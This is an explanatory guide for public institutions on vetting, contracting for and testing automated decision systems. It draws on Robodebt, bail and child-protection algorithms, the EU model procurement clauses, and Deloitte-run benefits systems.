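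The Ombudsman's clearance later turned out to rest on misleading information. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* reported that the National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it, because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. The Commission opened an investigation in April 2025, and in March 2026 it found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials during work on the Cabinet proposal. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct, and referred nobody for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

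The government settled a class action in 2020 that covered more than A$720 million in wrongly claimed debts, A$400 million in unlawful demands and A$112 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. Claimants returned to court with evidence from the inquiry, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the new total at about A$2.4 billion. Most of this, A$1.76 billion, is debts that the government cancelled or refunded, while it had promoted the scheme as a way to recover A$1.7 billion.

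The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered money from 381,000 people, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The higher figure may include people who received a demand but never paid. The inquiry also attributed at least three suicides to the scheme.

For a buyer, the written legal answer should quote the provision, name the official to whom it gives the decision, list the facts that official must establish and state who has to prove them. Robodebt changed the last two without a change in the law. A lawyer who does not report to the project should sign the answer, and any contrary advice should go to the approving official in full. The exercise is useful even when nobody doubts the institution's powers. Had Gothenburg's school authority written down that it must rank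 children by walking or cycling distance, somebody comparing that sentence with the software's straight lines would have seen the mismatch. (Some jurisdictions also require a formal impact assessment, which is a separate duty.)

### Whether the data measure the right thing

Robodebt's software needed a person's income in a given fortnight but used one twenty-sixth of their yearly income instead. Social scientists call the thing they want to know a construct and the available substitute a proxy. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition under which a model is valid if it closely reflects the construct its designer intends to measure. The paper is about predictive models, but Robodebt's simple division also failed this test.

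Coston and colleagues regard a proxy's plausibility as very weak evidence that it is valid, enough to rule out an absurd proxy but not to confirm a sensible-looking one. Comparing the proxy with a better measure in a sample of cases gives stronger evidence. The Department of Human Services could have done this in November 2014, but did not, when its staff applied averaging to cases from 2010–11 and 94% came out as overpaid. Either nearly everyone in the sample had under-reported their income, or the method was producing false debts for people with irregular work. Payslips from a few hundred of these cases would have shown which, and the department's officers had long experience of collecting them.

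Coston and colleagues suggest exposing a weak proxy by writing down what you would ask an oracle that could answer any question about the future, then comparing this with what the records contain. Their example is a child-protection hotline, where a call worker decides whether to have a report investigated. The worker would ask the oracle whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The records don't contain this. They show whether somebody reported the child again, but poor families and families of colour are more likely to be reported again whatever the real risk. They also show whether the authorities removed the child from home, but only for families that they investigated.

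*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines eight widely used or especially consequential systems and finds a gap of this kind in each. Five of them appear below.

| System and purpose | What the user wants to know | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, bail decisions | Risk if the court releases the defendant | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
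| Allegheny Family Screening Tool, child protection | Maltreatment | Foster placement or repeated referrals within two years |
| ImpactPro, extra medical care | Medical risk | Healthcare costs |
| Navigate, student support | Dropping out | Varies by school, for example enrolment until the next autumn |
| Facebook's suicide tool, welfare checks | Suicide risk | Whether someone assessed the person as high-risk |

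In the healthcare example, a model can predict costs correctly and still do harm. Black patients in the United States have had worse access to care, so they cost less than equally sick white patients, and the model underestimates how ill they are. A proxy can still be useful even if it differs from what the institution wants to measure. Coston and colleagues describe research in which children with higher Allegheny scores for the risk of removal from home were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury. Hospital visits do not depend on the child-protection agency's decisions, so they provide a partly independent check on the scores.

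Past decisions also distort the records. One model for predicting hospital readmission learned that patients with asthma were at low risk. Their risk was low because doctors tended to send them to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A hospital that used the score to choose whom to treat less intensively would have endangered these patients. For the same reason, a child-protection model can learn that a certain kind of family does well, even though these families did well because they received help.

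Institutions often never see the outcome for people they turned down. A lender does not learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and a court does not learn what jailed defendants would have done if released. Testing a system only on approved loans or released defendants can therefore produce good results but leave its accuracy for everyone else largely unknown. The people in the data may also come from somewhere else. Wang and colleagues describe the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool whose developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some of the places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in that data, so the tool's risk thresholds led courts to detain too many people.

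### Whether anyone can predict the outcome

Robodebt, like many rule-based systems, dealt with the past and did not need to predict anything. Decisions about bail, hiring and child protection, by contrast, depend partly on what someone will do. Wang and colleagues call a system "predictive optimization" if it uses machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and someone then makes a decision about that individual based on the prediction. This definition excludes software that applies hand-written eligibility rules and models that imitate past essay marks.

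They argue that such systems should be presumed illegitimate until the developer or the institution shows otherwise. To support this, they read 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose the eight case studies. They checked each case for seven flaws. Two are poor proxies and unrepresentative data, and the other five can occur even when the data are good.

Many social outcomes are hard to predict. COMPAS had access to 137 facts about each defendant, yet a simple model with two facts did almost as well. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. By the time independent researchers measured an AUC of 0.63,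 hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool. Even before testing a system on local cases, a buyer can ask whether anyone has predicted the outcome well anywhere.

An accurate prediction is also not enough to decide what to do. A model may correctly predict that a student will leave college, but extra tutoring will not keep a student who is leaving because their family is moving. The decision can also change the outcome. For example, setting a higher bail amount because a defendant looks risky can make that defendant more likely to reoffend.

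Errors fall unevenly on different groups, and better software cannot always prevent this. If the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another, a score that represents the same probability in both will generally produce different false positive rates. Somebody has to make a political choice about which kind of equality matters more.

People also need a way to challenge a wrong score, which means explaining the model to them, showing them their data and paying staff to review the case. Wang and colleagues found no adequate process for challenging scores in any of the eight systems, and they note that providing one would use up part of the promised savings.

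Finally, people adapt to a score once it affects them. The COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about whether defendants agree that some people must be treated roughly "just to send them a clear message", and defendants can easily guess which answer is better for them. A proposed score for allocating donor kidneys would have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age, weakening the incentive to look after one's kidneys. This was one reason the proposal failed.

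Wang and colleagues have concrete evidence for some of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, and only partial evidence for the rest, drawn from a closely related system or their own reasoning. They chose the eight systems for how serious and widespread they were, so the sample is not random. The study makes a good case that a new system of this type will have several of the flaws, but it does not measure how much harm the flaws cause or whether the processes that the systems replaced were any better. Wang and colleagues called such systems "presumptively illegitimate" in the abstract of their 2023 draft, but in the abstract published in 2024 they argue that the systems fail on their own terms.

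Still, it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the institution, because it has data that the people it scores do not have. How much proof it needs depends on the stakes. Wang and colleagues would require little proof from a travel agency that predicts who may want a holiday, and much more from a public body that can detain people who have nowhere else to go.

### Whether people do any better

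Few existing processes would survive the seven objections either. Two officials can read the same file and decide differently, and the same official may decide differently at another time of day. Managers rarely check these decisions against what happened later. People have biases too, and an institution can find these harder to correct in hundreds of staff than in one model. Written rules are more consistent but often crude. They class people as "poor" or "not poor" by an arbitrary income threshold, and sometimes give a group priority because it lobbied well. Wang and colleagues concede most of this, and also that a formal model can make discrimination easier to see.

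Slowness also harms people. The Department of Human Services found income mismatches for about 260,000 people in a single year and had the staff to review roughly 30,000. Rejecting automation would have left most of the others unexamined, and some of them had presumably received money they were not entitled to.

The best-known evidence that algorithms can beat people comes from bail decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) trained a model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released, and compared its ranking with judges' decisions. Judges released almost half of the defendants in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56% failed to appear and 63% were re-arrested. Stricter judges jailed more people, but they did not start with the riskiest. If they had followed the model's ranking, they could have reduced crime by the same amount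 while jailing fewer than half as many people. An institution that refuses to consider such a model is choosing to keep the judges' mistakes.

In another comparison, however, which Wang and colleagues cite, researchers found COMPAS no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. The two results do not contradict each other, because the earlier one concerns a research model and real judges, and this one concerns a commercial product and laypeople. But a buyer cannot use the research model's result to justify buying the commercial product.

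The bail result is strong because bail decisions suit prediction unusually well. US law lets bail judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, so a forecast covers much of what they must decide. Benefits decisions, by contrast, usually depend on present facts, and child-protection decisions have several aims. Coston and colleagues warn that a model that predicts only one of several aims can look better in a test than it is in use.

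The outcome also has to be close to what the institution cares about. Even in the bail study, predictions of missed court appearances deserve more trust than predictions of re-arrest, because courts record missed appearances directly, whereas re-arrest depends partly on where the police patrol.

Comparing a model with people also requires estimating what would have happened if people had made the opposite decision. Kleinberg and colleagues could do this because judges differed in strictness, so defendants whom a strict judge jailed could be compared with similar defendants whom a lenient judge released. An institution whose staff all apply the same policy cannot make this comparison. The gains are also simulated on the assumption that judges follow the ranking, but in practice judges who receive risk scores often override them.

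Kleinberg and co-authors have argued elsewhere that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one does not affect the rain, so a forecast is all you need. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real problem of this sort, and that the best action nearly always depends on what the action would change. They are probably too strict, since a forecast can improve a decision without settling it. But their objection is useful when an institution compares a model with remedies other than the one it has in mind. A model that ranks defendants for detention cannot show whether helping them get to court would work better.

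A simple formula that staff can work out by hand often performs about as well as machine learning. When it does, the institution may not need a supplier. The credit-scoring company FICO chose simpler models over complex ones because the complex ones were harder to explain and only slightly more accurate. When places or grants are scarce, an institution can draw lots among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Wang and colleagues suggest this for cases where nobody can predict success reliably. Drawing lots would be wrong for bail, where people have a strong claim to equal treatment. Sometimes it is better to reduce the shortage that made ranking necessary.

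Robodebt had simpler alternatives too. The department could have kept its officers' checks for the most suspicious cases and sent everyone else the letter its lawyer had suggested, with no debt figure. This would have recovered less money on paper. But the automated system was much faster than the officers mainly because it skipped the work of finding out what people had earned and when.

### Answers that should halt the project

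An institution should stop before it approaches a supplier if any of these is true:

- Nobody outside the project team can name the legal provision that permits the method, or a lawyer has advised against it and nobody has answered the advice.
- The decision turns on a fact that the data do not contain, and staff will not establish it before the institution acts against someone.
- Staff have compared the proposed proxy with the true facts in a sample of past cases, and it is wrong more often than the institution had agreed to accept.
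- The institution knows outcomes only for people it treated one way, and has no credible method of estimating them for the rest.
- Nobody can say what staff would do differently if the prediction were perfect.
- A simple rule, a formula or a change in the service would do about as well.
- The institution has not measured the errors, delays and costs of its present process, so it has nothing with which to compare the system. It can measure them and return to the question.
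- The expected savings depend on leaving out a check that the law requires, or on people failing to challenge wrong decisions.

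## Getting evidence and contractual rights from the supplier

An institution has the most power over a supplier before it signs the contract. Once it has decided that software can do the task and is permitted to, it should use that power to get evidence that the product works and the rights it will need if the product goes wrong. It should get the evidence first, because a supplier that cannot say how well its product works is unlikely to be able to repair it.

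### What suppliers disclose

In 2023 a group of US state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition and published the FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions for suppliers of AI systems. Hundreds of suppliers have used the form, which covers topics including training data, test results and intended use. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and drew on interviews with 19 people, nine from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Two of the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 for how much information they contained.

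Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One supplier described its data only as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results, although 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy. None of the suppliers that reported results had used public test data, so buyers could not compare products. One supplier answered the question about performance with a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which does not measure whether the reports are correct.

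Suppliers write so little for several reasons. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable register, so suppliers treat the form partly as an advertisement. They also know that competitors can use public-records laws to obtain what they send to a government, and some regard their methods as their main commercial advantage. Others build on another company's general-purpose model and cannot see its training data. Buyers don't always press suppliers for more detail. A finance specialist in a small city told the researchers that her office cared only whether the AI solved the problem, not how it worked.

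The low scores do not prove that the products are bad or untested. A supplier may have a thorough test report that it would show a serious customer in confidence but not post online. But a buyer who has seen only the FactSheet has no reason to assume that such a report exists. The coalition's review mainly checks whether suppliers have answered the questions, not whether the answers are accurate.

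Kuehnert and colleagues still think the form is useful for starting a conversation. It gives both sides shared terms and shows the buyer where to ask for more detail. For example, when a supplier writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", the buyer can ask who does the reviewing, what they see and how often they change a result. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone, and they expect buyers to need independent audits and trials as well. Security certificates don't replace those checks, because they cover the supplier's general practices and not how well a model performs.

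A supplier's other customers may be more informative than the supplier. When Arkansas was considering Deloitte for its benefits system in 2017, officials asked about problems elsewhere, particularly in Rhode Island, where a troubled launch in 2016 had delayed tens of thousands of payments. Deloitte replied that it did not believe any such system had required a "corrective action plan" in the previous five years. Officials could not tell from that answer how many defects there had been. A 2017 audit for Rhode Island's governor found that Deloitte had delivered a system "not functioning effectively", according to KFF Health News' *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems*. Arkansas gave Deloitte a $345 million contract, and a former state caseworker later said the new system "had a lot of bugs".

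### Following up a vague answer

One supplier in the FactSheet study reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A buyer can't interpret a figure like this without knowing which test cases the supplier used and how it scored the responses. The answers to the questions below would establish both.

| Question for the supplier | What the 90% could be hiding |
|---|---|
| Which version did you test, and when? | The product on sale may behave differently. |
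| What counted as a correct answer, and who decided? | The supplier's own staff may have accepted answers that a caseworker would reject. |
| Where did the test cases come from? | They may be easier than the buyer's, or come from places with other rules. |
| Had you used any of them to build or adjust the system? | The system may have learned the answers to the test. |
| How many cases were there, and did you leave any out? | The sample may be too small, or may exclude cases that the system could not process. |
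| What were the errors, and whom did they affect? | Most may be wrongful refusals, or fall on one group. |
| How would a simple rule or experienced staff have done on the same cases? | The system may add nothing. |
| Can we see the result for each case? | Without these, nobody can check the other answers. |

An accuracy figure is much less certain when it comes from a small test. If the software got 45 of 50 test cases right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%, even if the cases were a fair sample. With 5,000 cases and the same 90% score, the range shrinks to about 89% to 91%. It is just as important to compare the software's accuracy with that of a simple rule, because if 2% of claims are fraudulent, software that never flags a claim is 98% accurate.

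In an invented example, a useful answer might say that the supplier tested the current version on 3,000 benefit applications from two named counties, using only applications it had not used in development. Two experienced caseworkers decided each application without seeing the system's result, and a third settled their disagreements. The system matched their decisions in 2,700 cases, or 90%. Of its 300 errors, 240 were wrongful refusals, mostly of people with irregular earnings. The buyer then knows that the system errs mainly against applicants, and can include people with irregular earnings in its own tests.

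A supplier that builds on another company's model may be unable to describe the training data, but it should at least be able to name the model and version it uses and say what it has added. It can still test its finished product, so it should also be able to provide performance results.

### The EU's model clauses

Even good evidence describes the product only as it was when it was tested, so the institution needs a contract that lets it check the product again later. Published templates save it from writing one from scratch. The most detailed public template is probably the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). A group of public buyers and experts published this version in March 2025 to match the EU's AI Act. The clauses are not binding, and the Commission calls them a working document that does not reflect its official position.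 A buyer can also apply them to software that does not count as AI under the Act, which is useful for rule-based systems.

The model clauses have a lighter version for systems that pose less risk. *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that this version leaves out the detailed audit terms. A buyer should probably add those terms back if a supposedly low-risk system will decide real cases.

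Both versions need to be part of a full contract. *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, a critical commentary, points out that they do not cover acceptance, payment, delivery times or liability, and objects that they set no substantive requirements of their own. For accuracy, for example, the clauses' main text requires an "appropriate" level and refers to an annex, which is blank except for an instruction to describe the required levels. An institution that signs the template without filling in the annex has no contractual right to any specific level of accuracy.

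### Access for testing, data and logs

The EU clauses require the supplier to test the system before delivery, against measures and thresholds set in advance, and in the institution's environment on request. But the supplier runs the test, and delivery happens when the supplier announces that the system is ready. The institution should add the right to run its own tests on its own cases, and make acceptance and most of the first payment depend on the results. Otherwise it may learn too late, as Epic's hospital customers did, that the supplier's figures were too high. The right to test should continue after launch, and the institution should be free to share its results with other public bodies.

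To reconstruct the decision in each case, the institution needs logs of the data that went in, the software version, the rule or score that determined the result, and any change staff made. The Post Office lacked these records for Horizon because its contract with Fujitsu limited how many requests it could make for transaction records.

The EU clauses require the system to keep logs automatically, and the supplier must store any logs it controls and hand them over when the contract ends. Real-time access to the logs is optional. An institution that makes decisions about people should include it in the contract, with no limit on requests and no charge for each one. It should also include the optional clause on explanations, which requires the supplier to help explain individual decisions and allows the institution to pass the information on to the people concerned. Suppliers may resist this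 clause because it covers the source code and the data behind the system. An institution could accept a narrower version if it still lets a claimant's lawyer check how the system reached a result.

The clauses on data are firmer. The institution owns the data it supplies, including versions the supplier has cleaned or labelled, and the supplier cannot use that data for anything outside the contract unless an annex allows it. The institution can also demand the data back in a common file format of its choice. Without these terms, an institution that wants to test a rival product on its own past cases may have to ask its current supplier for them.

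### Audit

The EU clauses let the institution audit the supplier once a year, and again after any major change. The supplier must provide information, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. The institution can bring in an independent auditor and publish the conclusions. The institution pays the auditor and usually pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its time, but it owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds that the supplier has broken the terms. It can then set a reasonable deadline for repairs, and a supplier that misses the deadline is in default.

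One audit a year is too few if a serious fault appears a month after the last one. The institution should therefore add a right to audit whenever it has evidence of an error that may affect several people. It also needs money and staff to use these rights. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which audit rights proved useless because the systems were too complex or the suppliers barely cooperated. Naming the auditor and setting aside the fee before signing the contract would show whether the institution intends to audit.

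### What a buyer cannot repair from outside

Some buyers accept a closed model because they expect to correct its results later. McConvey and colleagues tested this approach for early warning systems, which colleges use to predict which students are unlikely to finish, so that advisers can contact them. The supplier usually controls the model, and the college sees only the scores. The researchers could not experiment on the commercial system at an Ontario college, so they built a substitute from the records of 168,550 students there, using half of the records for training. They then tested corrections to its results without inspecting or retraining the model, since a college could do neither with a supplier's model.

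Six published methods for adjusting a model's predictions after it has made them, with the aim of treating groups of students more equally, were tested on the records of 42,138 students set aside for this purpose. None brought consistent improvement, and some hardly changed anything. One made the model predict success for about half of every group, which was equal but flagged the other half for help. In a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would then have had about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

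Another correction was meant to make the model recognise successful men and women equally well. It nearly did, but by predicting success for far more people, including many who went on to fail or leave. Before the correction, the model missed 56% of the women and 41% of the men who would not succeed; afterwards, it missed 84% and 73%. A manager who checked only the chosen fairness measure would have seen an improvement, even though many more struggling students were left off the advisers' lists.

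Two methods widened an existing gap. The model predicted success for about 92% of international students and 76% of domestic ones. As the researchers had set them up, both methods treated the smaller group, international students, as the disadvantaged one and raised its predictions further. With one method, the share of struggling international students that the model missed rose from 56% to 77%.

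None of the six methods changed the model that produced the predictions. A college that has only the scores and its own records cannot change which facts the supplier's model uses, how success is defined or whose records the model was trained on, and it may not even know these details. The contract should therefore require the supplier to disclose them, and to retrain the model if error rates differ between groups by more than an agreed amount.

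Access to the model would not have solved everything, because measures of fairness still conflict when groups finish at different rates. The mistake about international students also came from a setting that a careful user could change. When the researchers defined disadvantage by the lowest predicted success, one of the two methods cut the gap from about 16 points to under 9, although it then missed more struggling domestic students. The study gives buyers good reason not to rely on correcting a closed model through its scores. It does not show how much they would gain from opening the model, because it has no comparison with a college that could retrain its own.

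### Deloitte and the states

At least 25 US states have hired Deloitte to build or run the systems that decide who gets Medicaid and other benefits. Michigan's contracts have been worth about $768 million since 2006, according to *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled*, a July 2026 investigation by KFF Health News. The investigation found that Michigan's system had wrongly denied Medicaid benefits to disabled people or had placed them in plans with much narrower coverage.

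The investigation could not establish how many people this affected. Noon's lawyer said her organisation hears of two or three refusals a month from the programme for disabled people who work. Enrolment in the wider category that includes disabled people fell by 10% in about four years. A former head of the state's mental health association found this unusual because people mostly leave the category only when they die or recover. The state attributes the fall partly to renewals after the pandemic and to people moving into other categories.

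Deloitte responds to such reports by saying that the states own the systems and specify what they do. "They're not Deloitte systems," Kenneth Smith, the executive in charge of this business, told KFF Health News in 2024. This is partly fair, because states decide their policies and their staff make mistakes too. A Nashville woman lost her coverage, and the hospital cancelled her operations, after Tennessee moved its records to a new Deloitte-built system that merged her family with another one. A state official attributed this to rules that the state and Deloitte had designed together, and to a worker's typing error two years earlier.

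But a state can own a system and still be unable to run it. Michigan's auditor general found in 2010 that the state could not maintain its system independently because the contractor "did not transfer knowledge and skills" to state officials. By then the original contract of roughly $70 million had grown by $50 million. Michigan says it can now run the system without help. Even so, its contracts have made Deloitte responsible for developing, maintaining and operating the system since 2006, and the latest one, worth $197.4 million, lasts until 2030.

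### Notice of changes

In 2022 Florida got federal approval to extend mothers' Medicaid coverage after a birth from two months to twelve. A state employee later testified that officials discovered in April 2023 that the state's Deloitte-run Medicaid system had gone back to two. The Deloitte director responsible for the system first told the court that it had been providing twelve months. He then said that the problem was not a defect, though Deloitte had fixed it free of charge, and that a separate fault in loading old records might have caused some mothers to lose coverage. He did not know how many, according to KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions*.

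The EU clauses require the supplier to reassess the system and update its documents after a "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or the system's purpose. A supplier could reasonably decide that most updates are too small to qualify, yet changing one rule can affect every new mother in a state. The contract should therefore require advance notice of every release, with a list of changes. It should also give the institution time to run a fixed set of test cases on the new version, and the right to keep the old version until the new one passes. The notice should cover components from other companies, including general-purpose models, which their suppliers sometimes withdraw.

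### Deadlines and payment for repairs

Deloitte says that it fixes defects without charge and that change requests cover other work, such as updates to carry out a new policy. In practice the two are hard to separate. Beverly Likens of Kentucky lost her Medicaid in June 2023, partly because an error stopped her online application from going through. A lawyer got her coverage back quickly, but the state took ten months to put in the first part of a fix, through a change request that cost $522,455 and took more than 3,500 hours of work. Kentucky called the problem a "limitation of the system rather than technical issues".

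Such labels can determine who pays and how long people wait. In Tennessee, the maximum that Deloitte could earn from work outside the original contract rose from $103.6 million to $417 million in four years. The state says it never pays for correcting a supplier's errors and that the money went on modernisation and new federal requirements. The increase therefore doesn't measure the cost of defects, but it shows how much a supplier can gain from work classed as a change.

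The contract should define a defect by its result. If the system gives a result that breaks the law or the agreed rules, the supplier has to repair it, whatever the cause. The repair should come before any dispute about who pays, because people could otherwise be left without medicine. If the parties cannot agree on payment afterwards, an independent expert should decide. A supplier can fairly charge for implementing a new law or correcting an instruction that the institution got wrong. Suppliers will probably raise their prices to cover these terms, but at least the institution will see the cost before it signs.

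Each class of defect needs its own deadline. An error that stops benefits might require a manual workaround within a day and a permanent repair within two weeks, while a misaligned heading can wait for the next release. The EU clauses only require the supplier to take corrective action "immediately", which gives no date to enforce. Workarounds need an expiry date too. Texas had 45 of them in use in 2023, and one was nearly 14 years old.

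The supplier's obligation to repair a defect should also cover the cases it has already affected. In April 2022 Georgia identified a defect that made its benefits system miscalculate how much food aid and cash assistance to take back from overpaid families. The defect may have affected more than 25,000 cases, and some families lost their entire benefit. The state installed a fix in February 2024, but correcting the existing cases in one batch required a separate change request. If a contract treats that correction as an extra, the institution may be unable to undo errors made before the fix.

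Penalties have to be large enough to make the supplier fix the problem. A state audit in 2020 found errors in 67% of the Colorado benefit notices it sampled, including a letter from December 2019 that asked for a reply by September 2011. After what the state's top Medicaid official called "intense negotiations", Deloitte, the supplier, gave the state a $5 million credit toward further work, about 1.4% of its $354 million contract. A second audit in 2023 found problems in 90% of the notices it sampled. The two samples may not be strictly comparable, but they give no sign that the credit solved the problem.

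### Liability

When a system harms people, they usually sue the institution rather than the supplier. Medicaid recipients in Tennessee sued the state, not its supplier Deloitte, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that the state had broken the law. Neither of the two class actions over Rhode Island's system named Deloitte either. In the Horizon case, the British government, not Fujitsu, has so far paid the postmasters' compensation.

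The EU clauses require the supplier to cover claims over intellectual property, data protection and equivalent rights that arise from using the system. They do not specifically cover the costs that follow a wrong decision, such as reopening thousands of cases, paying arrears and answering a lawsuit. The main contract should assign these costs to the supplier to the extent that the supplier caused them. That contract will almost certainly cap the supplier's liability. The institution can check whether the cap is high enough by estimating what it would cost to put right a single faulty rule that had run for a year. If the cap is a small fraction of that sum, the institution would bear most of the cost of such an error, even if the supplier caused it.

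The institution remains responsible whatever evidence and contractual rights it gets from the supplier. It has to correct the decision and compensate the person without waiting for the supplier to pay.

### Payment incentives

How an institution pays its supplier affects what the supplier gains from an error. Deloitte estimated that it would need about 28,000 hours to revise the notices in which Florida tells people that their Medicaid is ending. The state had set aside only 12,600 hours a year for all revisions. A Deloitte director agreed under cross-examination that extra hours mean more revenue. Deloitte later offered to do narrower work in 12,000 hours, which doesn't prove that the first estimate was too high. But a supplier paid by the hour earns less if it builds a system that is easy to change.

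The federal government reimburses 90% of what states spend on developing these systems and 75% of what they spend on running them, which probably weakens the states' motive to resist high prices. A fixed yearly fee that covers all repairs gives the supplier a reason to prevent defects, but also a reason to deny that they exist. It therefore works only if the institution has logs and can run its own tests.

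In January 2026, Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people over 65, began a programme called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Technology companies in six states use AI and other software to help review whether certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, meet Medicare's coverage rules. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency in charge, designed the programme to pay the companies a share of the spending their reviews prevent. Its published design adjusts the payment for the quality of the reviews, and only a licensed clinician can decide that a request does not meet the rules.

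Medicare generally pays doctors for each service, which rewards unnecessary ones. A company paid a share of the savings has a reason to look for these, while a reviewer on a flat fee has little. But wrongful refusals also reduce spending, so the company can profit from them too. Suppose a company receives 10% of averted spending and refuses 1,000 treatments at $5,000 each. 200 of the treatments were justified, but only 30 of those patients appeal and win. If the institution deducts only those 30 from the savings, the company still earns $85,000 from the other 170 wrongful refusals (170 × $5,000 × 10%), and it would earn more if fewer patients appealed.

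Requiring a clinician to make the decision reduces this risk, but by less if the clinician works for the company that earns the fee. Quality adjustments help if they outweigh the gain and someone independent measures the quality. An institution that wants to pay for savings should have its own experts review a random sample of refusals and approvals, including refusals that nobody appealed. It should then deduct the estimated value of all wrongful refusals, plus a penalty. If it cannot afford that review, it should pay a flat fee.

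### Exit

A right to end the contract is of little use if nobody else can run the system. The Post Office has spent years trying to leave Horizon. The EU clauses address part of this problem by requiring the supplier to hand over the logs when the contract ends and the data sets on request, except for any supplier data exempted in an annex. They also include an option requiring the supplier to provide what the institution needs to manage the system's risks by itself. But they do not require the supplier to train a successor or keep the service running during a handover.

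The main contract should do both, at prices agreed before signing, while the institution can still choose another supplier. For custom software, it should also give the institution the source code, the instructions for building and installing the system, and the right to let another firm work on it. Suppliers of standard products often refuse to hand over their code. The institution then needs at least its complete case records and its own rules in a form that another product can use.

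Michigan's experience suggests testing the handover before accepting the system. Staff who do not work for the supplier could use the documentation to restore a copy of the system, change one rule and explain the results of ten cases. If they fail, the institution should withhold the final payment until the supplier has taught them how.

### Refusals that should end the purchase

A small institution will not get every term in this section. Suppliers of widely used products often offer a standard contract, and McConvey and colleagues note that single colleges have little bargaining power in a concentrated market. Institutions can negotiate together or share their test results, and they can give up some rights when a system only sorts post or drafts letters that staff rewrite. But for a system that affects people's money, health, education or freedom, an institution should buy elsewhere or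 keep its present process if the supplier refuses to do any of the following:

- Explain how it obtained its performance figures, even in confidence, or provide results for individual test cases.
- Let the institution test the system on its own cases before it is bound to accept and pay for it.
- Give the institution a record of each decision that is complete enough to explain the result and check it.
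- Allow an independent audit when there is evidence of a serious error.
- Announce changes before they take effect, and leave time to test them.
- Repair errors that harm people by a fixed date, before the parties have settled who pays.
- Correct the past cases that an error affected, as well as the code.
- Accept a payment scheme under which it cannot profit from wrongful refusals or from its own defects.
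- Return the institution's records in a usable format, and keep the service running while a successor takes over.

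## Testing the system on the institution's own cases

A supplier's test results show how a system performed on cases the supplier chose, so an institution has to find out how it will perform on the institution's own cases. The institution first runs the system on past cases for which it has established the right answers, and counts the errors. It then runs the system on new cases without acting on the outputs, which is called a shadow run. Neither trial needs much technology. Most of the effort goes into establishing the right answers and deciding beforehand how many errors are too many.

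### Choosing the cases

Staff draw a random sample from a list of every case the institution received in a recent period, usually a full year. The list has to include withdrawn applications, files with missing documents and cases that went to a specialist, because the system will receive those too. Staff leave out of the sample any records the supplier has used to build or adjust the system.

A random sample shows how often the system errs in everyday work, but it contains few unusual cases. Staff therefore pick a second set of unusual cases by hand, such as those of a parent who shares custody or a claimant with two jobs and a foreign pension. Caseworkers and the people who hear appeals usually know which cases cause trouble. The institution should report results for the two sets separately, because a combined error rate would not describe any real workload.

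The hand-picked set matters most for rule-based software. Such software normally treats identical cases identically, so one well-chosen case can expose a faulty rule. But if a rule applies to one case in 10,000, a random sample of several hundred will probably miss it. Testers should write at least one case for every rule, and three for every limit: just below it, at it and just above it. These cases can be invented. A test case about a student who worked for only half the year would have exposed the error in Robodebt's averaging, provided that someone calculated her debt from the law and not from the software's specification.

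### Establishing the right answers

Two experienced caseworkers independently decide each case using the original documents, and a third settles any disagreement. None of them should see the system's output or the original decision, because people who have seen an answer tend to find reasons for it.

The institution should record how often the first two caseworkers disagreed. If they disagreed in 12 of 100 cases, a system that differs from the agreed answer in 8 of those 100 may be doing as well as a person. Frequent disagreement can also mean that the rules are too vague to test a system against.

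Testers have to compare the system's results with correct answers obtained independently of it. Post Office auditors missed Horizon's errors because they relied on its figures. An institution can make a similar mistake by treating its past decisions as the correct answers, since some of them were wrong and others may rest on the same faulty data that the new system will use. When a case depends on a fact, testers should establish that fact themselves, for example by collecting payslips or measuring the walking route to a school.

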